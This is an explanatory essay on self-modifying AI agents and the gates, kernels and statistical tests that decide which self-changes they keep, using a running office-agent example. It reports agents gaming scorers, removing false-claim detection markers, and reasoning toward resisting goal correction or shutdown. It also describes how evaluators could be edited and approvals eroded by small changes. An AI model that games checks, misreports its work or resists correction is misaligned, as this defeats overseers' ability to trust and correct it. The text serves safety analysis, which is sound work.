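A proof that a rewrite raises utility also depends on which utility the agent uses. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess program that earns rewards for legal moves and for winning. The program discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move and set its utility to 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future.

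Suppose the wholesaler's agent scores 0.6 a day for keeping price lists up to date, and its discount factor is 0.9. Continuing this work is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total. The agent finds a settings file where it can replace its goal with a constant score of 1. It can make the change while doing today's work, but from tomorrow it would have no reason to update another list.

| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | How it expects to behave later | Keeping the goal | Changing the goal |
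|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | As now, or as the new goal directs | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | As now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | As the new goal directs | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because the new goal would give it a score of 1 every day, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent sees no difference between changing its goal and keeping it, so it might change it by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it foresees that, if it changed it, it would do today's work and then nothing useful.

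Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each result. They show that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that goal in the situations it actually reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain, and Everitt and colleagues extend it to agents that may choose either option in a tie.

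The proof assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it and what the consequences would be, but real agents have to learn this. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so an agent could keep its goal and still tamper with the evidence, for example by altering the program that reports whether the price lists are up to date.

### Mortal agents

Ring and Orseau (2011) study that kind of tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They give an idealised agent a "delusion box", which lets it alter its own inputs however it likes, and make it mortal, meaning that its environment can read and overwrite its code. They find that, in reasonable circumstances, a reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like one whose sole task is to preserve its code. The agent can use the box to give itself full reward forever, so it can lose that reward only if something changes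 its code. Of the four kinds of agent they compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves completely as expected.

Everitt and colleagues think a hedonistic agent could end up in a similar state and be hard to stop, although it might also become indifferent to shutdown. If an agent cares only about preserving its code, a manager who tries to halt it threatens the one thing it values. Self-modification therefore matters to the first assumption, that the stop works whatever the agent wants, because an agent that was harmless when somebody approved it might later acquire a reason to resist.

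### Why a stable goal resists correction

The realistic agent looks like the safe choice only while its goal is right. Suppose the manager discovers that the agent's goal counts live contracts as clutter, and she wants to correct it. By its present goal, the agent expects to score 0.6 a day if nobody interferes, for a total of 6. If she corrects the goal, the agent will keep the contracts and score only 0.4 a day by its present goal, for a total of 4.

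The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, and would give up as much as 2 points to do so. Adopting her goal, like adopting the constant score, would achieve less of the agent's current goal, so the agent rejects it even though hers is better. The Gödel machine has the same problem, because it may change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. The theorem that makes self-modification safe thus gives the agent a reason to violate the corrigibility requirements of Soares and colleagues.

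The same agent may also want to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues point out that if its designers let experience gradually replace its goal, it will prefer to keep its current goal. A better design gives the agent one fixed goal, such as doing what the manager wants, and treats her corrections as evidence about that goal. The agent then has the same reason to defer to her as the off-switch agent, with the same limits.

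An ignorant agent doesn't take changes to itself into account, so it would have no reason to resist her. But it also wouldn't try to avoid a change that ruined it, so a runtime would have to keep it from damaging itself by accident.

### What a runtime can prove

Proof is much more useful for a kernel than for a whole agent. Suppose the wholesaler's kernel bases each decision on three facts: whether the agent's request is to read, write or delete a file, whether the file belongs to sales or payroll, and whether the manager has consented. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. Under her rules the kernel should allow five of them and refuse seven, and a program can quickly confirm that none of the five is a deletion without consent. A kernel that handles arbitrary file names has too many cases to list, but programmers can still prove the same property from its code.

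Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because the kernel follows fixed rules instead of acting on new proofs, and it doesn't have to approve its own replacement. The people who check the kernel trust the theory from outside. If the agent were allowed to replace both the kernel and the proof checker, the theorem would become an obstacle again.

The proof covers only the decision function. It doesn't show that the file carries the right label, that the consent came from the manager, or that every deletion passes through the kernel. But the proof doesn't depend on which model the agent uses, so the kernel will still refuse a deletion without consent if the agent rewrites its notes or switches to a newly trained model.

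Nobody can prove in the same way that the new model will behave well. A network's code is exact, but "recognises a live contract" has no definition that a proof could use, and the model will handle contracts unlike any its developers have seen. Designers must therefore rely on evidence for the learned part, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when it tests its rewrites instead of proving that they are improvements.

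## Self-modification allowed by tests and approval: two agent systems of 2026

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-rewriting system that began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with few descendants and high scores on a set of programming tasks. That agent reads its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

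After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the software around it, such as a more precise file-editing tool. Keeping weaker versions in the archive helped, because the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

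But a test measures only what its designers thought to measure. In a side experiment, the system was supposed to make fewer false claims, such as claiming to have run tests that it hadn't run. The Decoder reports that in some cases the system removed the markers used to detect those claims, which improved its score without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* suggests that such failures are common. In that study, agents optimised code to raise a public score, while other tasks were kept hidden from them. In one setting, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the public score without a real gain, compared with 46.8% in another.

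Zhang and colleagues ran everything in a sandbox and did not let the system change the archive or how it chose parents. They also suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. Two systems from 2026 have a part like this, but each uses it mainly to decide which changes an agent may keep.

### From a failure to a rule

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* describes a system that changes an agent while it works, in four steps.

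1. Detect: after each turn, an evaluation program scores the agent's progress between 0 and 1. It raises a warning if ten scores in a row bring no real gain and the best so far is below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best.
2. Notice: the program posts the warning in a workspace outside the conversation. If a more detailed check confirms a failure, it also saves the session as a case for replay.
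3. Heal: the agent reads the notice, looks at what went wrong and writes a rule for itself.
4. Validate: a gate outside the agent tests the rule and decides whether the agent may keep it.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has overwritten a current price list and writes the rule "check the date inside a file before replacing it". The gate adds the rule and re-runs up to three similar failures and up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions where something went well. The agent keeps the rule only if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failures and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

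When work can't be replayed, the gate checks the next three sessions instead. This test is much weaker because it includes no protected cases. If there are no earlier sessions to compare with, the gate sets the earlier failure rate at 100%, so a rule passes if the failure is absent from even one of the three sessions.

A rule under test is already in force, because otherwise nobody could observe its effect. A bad rule can therefore do damage before the gate rejects it, and the rejection won't restore any files.

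The agent can write and retire rules, but it can't change the system that evaluates them. If it could edit the evaluator, the gate or the saved cases, it could pass any rule it liked, for example by deleting the cases that the rule fails. If it could edit the record of promotions, it could hide why a rule had passed. The design assumes that the agent isn't trying to get round these limits, and doesn't defend against an agent that stores its habits somewhere else or manipulates the evaluator.

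### What the gate caught and what it may have missed

The researchers ran four models on four sets of tasks, with and without the harness. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244. Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had fixed the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work, so a gate that checked only for the fix would have accepted it.

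The gate probably missed many other harmful rules. If a rule damages 10% of previously successful work, two protected cases chosen at random will both miss the damage 81% of the time. On command-line tasks, where replay was impossible, the gate rejected no rules.

The agents did slightly better with the harness in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were statistically clear. In the largest comparison, the average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The consistent direction suggests a real benefit, but the study had no runs in which agents kept every rule they wrote, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the gate. The harness also raised costs by 72%, and the work took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

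### A kernel that grades its own agents

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that one person runs with a laptop and a cloud account. It searches for better solutions to problems where a program can check the answer, such as finding a smaller circuit. Its editable part, which Ganesan calls the genome, holds prompts, tools, notes and the procedure for proposing changes to the genome. The kernel holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the gate.

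The kernel rejects any proposed change that alters even one byte of its own files. It runs solutions in a separate sandbox and ignores the agent's account of what it did. It tests a change to the genome by comparing the new version with the current one on two sets of tasks. The new version's score may be at most 0.03 lower on either set, and its cost may be at most 1.5 times the current version's.

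If a change raises the score by more than 0.3, the kernel holds it until a person has reviewed it. This is a sensible precaution, because a sudden large gain may mean the agent has found a flaw in the scoring. However, a change that exploits a flaw for a gain of 0.25 would pass without review.

So far the gate has graded only one change that the system wrote for itself, a set of four notes on how to do research. With the notes, the score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the cost doubled, so the gate rejected them. The original genome produced all the research results. Ganesan says he has no evidence yet that the system improves itself, and the kernel's rules for self-modification remain largely untested.

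### Agents that gamed the scoring

Agents put the scoring of research solutions to a much harder test, exploiting lenient scoring programs on four occasions, usually within one round of work. One case involved a tiny network for adding numbers, one involved a quantum code, and two involved a search for planets in telescope data. In two cases, the agents disclosed the exploit before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. One group reported it when asked to list risks for a reviewer, and another agent wrote its intention in its notebook.

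Reading the notebooks is a low-effort way to detect gaming, as Ganesan concludes, but on these numbers it would have missed half the cases. He also didn't search the records systematically for attempts to read hidden data or leave the sandbox, so his seeing none is only weak evidence that there were none.

The gaming affected a noticeable share of the apparent progress. In 104 recorded runs, agents beat their starting score 39 times, and eight of those gains came wholly or partly from scoring that Ganesan later corrected. He reports that it helped to hide test data and to try each scoring program on known good and bad answers.

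In the system's autonomous mode, an agent writes the scoring program, and three checks replace a person's approval. The kernel runs the program on cases with known answers, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third agent checks the final result without seeing the program. In one of three autonomous runs, the task was to sort with as few comparisons as possible, but the program gave lower scores to better solutions. The record of 180 comparisons earned 0.455, and a solution with 179 would have earned 0.364.

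None of the checks caught the error, because they tested whether the program recognised valid solutions, not whether it ranked them correctly. No agent found a better solution, so the error did no harm. Human approval might not have prevented it, since Ganesan made the same mistake on a chip-design task. He cancelled that run before any agent started work.

### What 200 clean cases show

Suppose the wholesaler's gate replays 200 cases with a new rule and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of 200 clean results is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is

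p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

The manager can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1.5%, which still allows about 150 failures in 10,000 actions.

| Clean cases | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | about 7,800 |
| 5 | 45% | about 4,500 |
| 200 | 1.5% | about 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

The Self-Healing Harness replays at most two protected cases, which show very little by themselves. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the agent's future work, but sessions saved last spring may not resemble this autumn's work, particularly if the agent's new behavior has changed how people use the folder.

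Testing many changes weakens the result further. A rule with a true failure rate of 1.5% has about a 5% chance of passing all 200 test cases. If the agent proposes 30 such rules and each is tested on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 79%. To be 95% confident about all 30 together, the manager has to accept a higher limit on each rule's failure rate, about 3.2%.

Even that limit holds only if the agent wrote all 30 rules before seeing any results. If it revises its rules after seeing which cases failed, the rules may fit only those 200 cases. For example, a rule that names the exact contracts in the test files would pass every time without protecting any other contracts.

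Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how much this matters. Their agents revised their own prompts, tools and memory over 30 rounds, and the gates tested the changes on samples from the same 200 examples. A simple gate accepted every change that raised the score. On a separate set of test examples, an average of 45.59% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. A gate that required more evidence and corrected for reused examples reduced this to 2.78%.

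The simple gate's agents still gained almost as much on average as the careful gate's (23.6 percentage points compared with 24.8), because the simple gate also accepted many more of the good changes. The difference may hardly matter for a research tool, but it matters more if one of the bad changes leads an agent to delete contracts.

The careful gate's results are better than its guarantee, which is only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes will lower the score by 10 points or more. The guarantee also depends on an assumed limit on the bias from reusing examples, which Gao and colleagues don't know how to estimate exactly from data.

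Stricter gates instead reject too many changes. *SGM* (2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate and points out that a gate can trivially avoid bad changes by rejecting everything. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one version of that gate rejected every change, and another accepted three in 900 rounds.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that handles an unlimited series of changes by giving each one a smaller share of a fixed error budget. For example, the manager could allow a 2.5% risk of error for the first change, half that for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the tenth change, she would need about 660 clean cases to establish the same 1.5% limit that 200 establish for a single change. Such a gate may eventually stop accepting changes, and she would then have to decide whether the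 agent had changed enough.

### What an approval covers

Suppose the manager tried out the agent in January and approved it. By June it has written itself 60 rules. Her approval of the January version lapsed with the first new rule, unless she also approved the procedure for adding rules, in which case her approval extends to every version that the gate lets through.

Approving versions one at a time soon becomes unmanageable. The Self-Healing Harness promoted an average of 78 rules per run, and a reviewer facing that many will start approving them without reading them. Approving the procedure instead takes less time, but the manager then has to judge the gate, which is harder than judging the agent. She needs to know how few sessions the gate replays and what it doesn't measure.

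She can also infer little from January's good results about how later versions of the agent will turn out. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between a coding agent's performance and its potential to improve itself further.

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or another system without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Two of their recommendations help without settling the criteria. They recommend that leading developers fully understand how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe, and that they not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

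The Self-Healing Harness records the case and the improvement that justified each rule, so the manager can know the facts. She can understand them only if she also knows what the test left out, for example whether any replayed session involved a contract. No person takes part in promoting a rule, so the scientists' condition is met only if approving the procedure counts as approving each change. The Infinity Machine's automatic approval relies on AI agents to assess evidence. Clymer and colleagues warn against this, and the reversed score shows why. However, their paper is about companies that automate most of their own AI research, and an office agent that rewrites its notes needs less scrutiny.

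### Small changes that add up

Suppose the agent proposes to ask the manager only about deletions of more than 20 files, since she always approves the small ones, and she agrees. A month later it proposes to delete files in batches of ten, so that mistakes are easier to reverse, and she agrees again. From then on, the agent never has to ask her about a deletion. Each change had a good reason, and a test of either one alone might have found nothing wrong.

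The Self-Healing Harness study found a decline that no single rule explains. With one model, the harness raised the average score by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks but lowered it by 0.016 in the last quarter, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed the gate, but the rules may have conflicted, or there may have been too many for the model to use well. A second check replays all the saved cases with all the active rules, but it reacts only when a saved case drops by at least 0.05, and this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks.

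Small changes in the same direction can also add up. The Infinity Machine's gate compares each new version with the current one, so ten accepted changes could lower a score by a total of 0.3 without any of them exceeding the 0.03 limit. Five changes that each raised the cost by half would make the agent 7.6 times as expensive.

The gate can prevent such drift by comparing every new version with a fixed one that a person approved. The Self-Healing Harness partly does this, because its saved cases keep their original scores. But a large change isn't necessarily bad. After seeing the agent work, the manager may be glad in December to have a version she would have refused in January.

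A better test is whether she would approve the whole difference if she saw January's version and today's side by side. The two changes to the deletion rules would fail, because she would see that the agent used to ask about every deletion and now asks about none. A runtime could require this comparison after every 20 changes, for example. It could also keep the consent rule in the kernel, where no number of notes can weaken it.

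### Who may change the gate

An agent that can change the gate its changes must pass can lower the standard for every later change. Some recent systems have part of this ability. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Infinity Machine can also edit its procedure for proposing changes, but not the gate. This limit is reasonable because changes proposed by a bad procedure still have to pass the same test.

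Somebody has to be able to change the kernel, because otherwise any mistakes in the gate would be permanent. In his project, Ganesan did this himself. He had to rewrite the scoring of the planet search four times, twice because agents had exploited it. He also replaced the research strategies that the agents drew on, and the next sessions produced some of the best results. Under his rules these were changes to the kernel, so they never had to pass the gate that the agent's four notes failed.

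A person's changes to a gate therefore need their own test. Ganesan would have caught his reversed score if he had given the program two valid solutions and checked that the better one scored higher. For a gate that judges rules, the 211 harmful rules that the Self-Healing Harness rejected would make a good test set, because a revised gate ought to reject most of them again.

Somebody then has to decide what belongs in that test set, and somebody else has to check that decision. In practice one checker may be enough, because gates change much less often than agents do, so a second person has time to examine each change properly. In the wholesaler's case, the second person shouldn't work for the supplier, which may want a lenient gate because it makes its agent seem to improve faster. If the manager's approval was based on the old gate, she should have to renew that approval when the gate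 changes.

### Written rules and trained weights

None of these systems changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because of its cost. A written rule helps a reviewer because the manager can read it, see when the agent added it, and delete it without touching the other 59.

She can't do that with a change to the weights. One round of training may alter billions of numbers, and nobody can identify the ones that make the agent treat old contracts as clutter. The supplier can restore the previous version exactly, but the model would lose everything else it had learned in that round. Harmful changes may also be hard to recognise beforehand. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents could produce large amounts of training data that give a model dangerous knowledge or goals. A reviewer might have to find the problem among millions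 of harmless examples.

A gate can test new weights on 200 cases just as it tests a new rule, and the same arithmetic applies. But a rule about price lists mostly affects work with price lists, whereas training can change the model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the training examples. The protected cases would therefore have to cover much more of the agent's work.

Readable rules can still have unexpected effects. The 211 harmful rules were all in ordinary language, and each had solved the problem it was written for. A rule's effect also depends on the model that applies it. Zhang and colleagues gave their first and best agents other models and tested them again on SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the first solved 19.0%, but with o3-mini the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. If the wholesaler's supplier replaces the model, the gate will have to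 test all 60 rules again, even though their wording is unchanged.
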